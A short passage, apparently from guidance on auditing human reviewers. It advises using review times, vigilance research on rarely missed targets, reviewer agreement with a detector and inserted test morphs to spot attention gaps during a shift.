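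Review times can give an earlier warning. An approval that takes less time than opening the file is a clear sign of an attention gap. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people had been answering faster before they missed a rare target than before they caught one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and attribute most such misses to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). If reviewers get faster and flag less as a shift goes on, the organisation should compare their miss rates at the beginning and end of the shift.

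Near-total agreement between reviewers and a detector is also suspicious, especially if it continues when the tester makes the detector give wrong answers. When reviewers flag an inserted item, the tester should ask them why, because a reviewer who flags a morph for its odd file name has spotted the test item without detecting the morphing.
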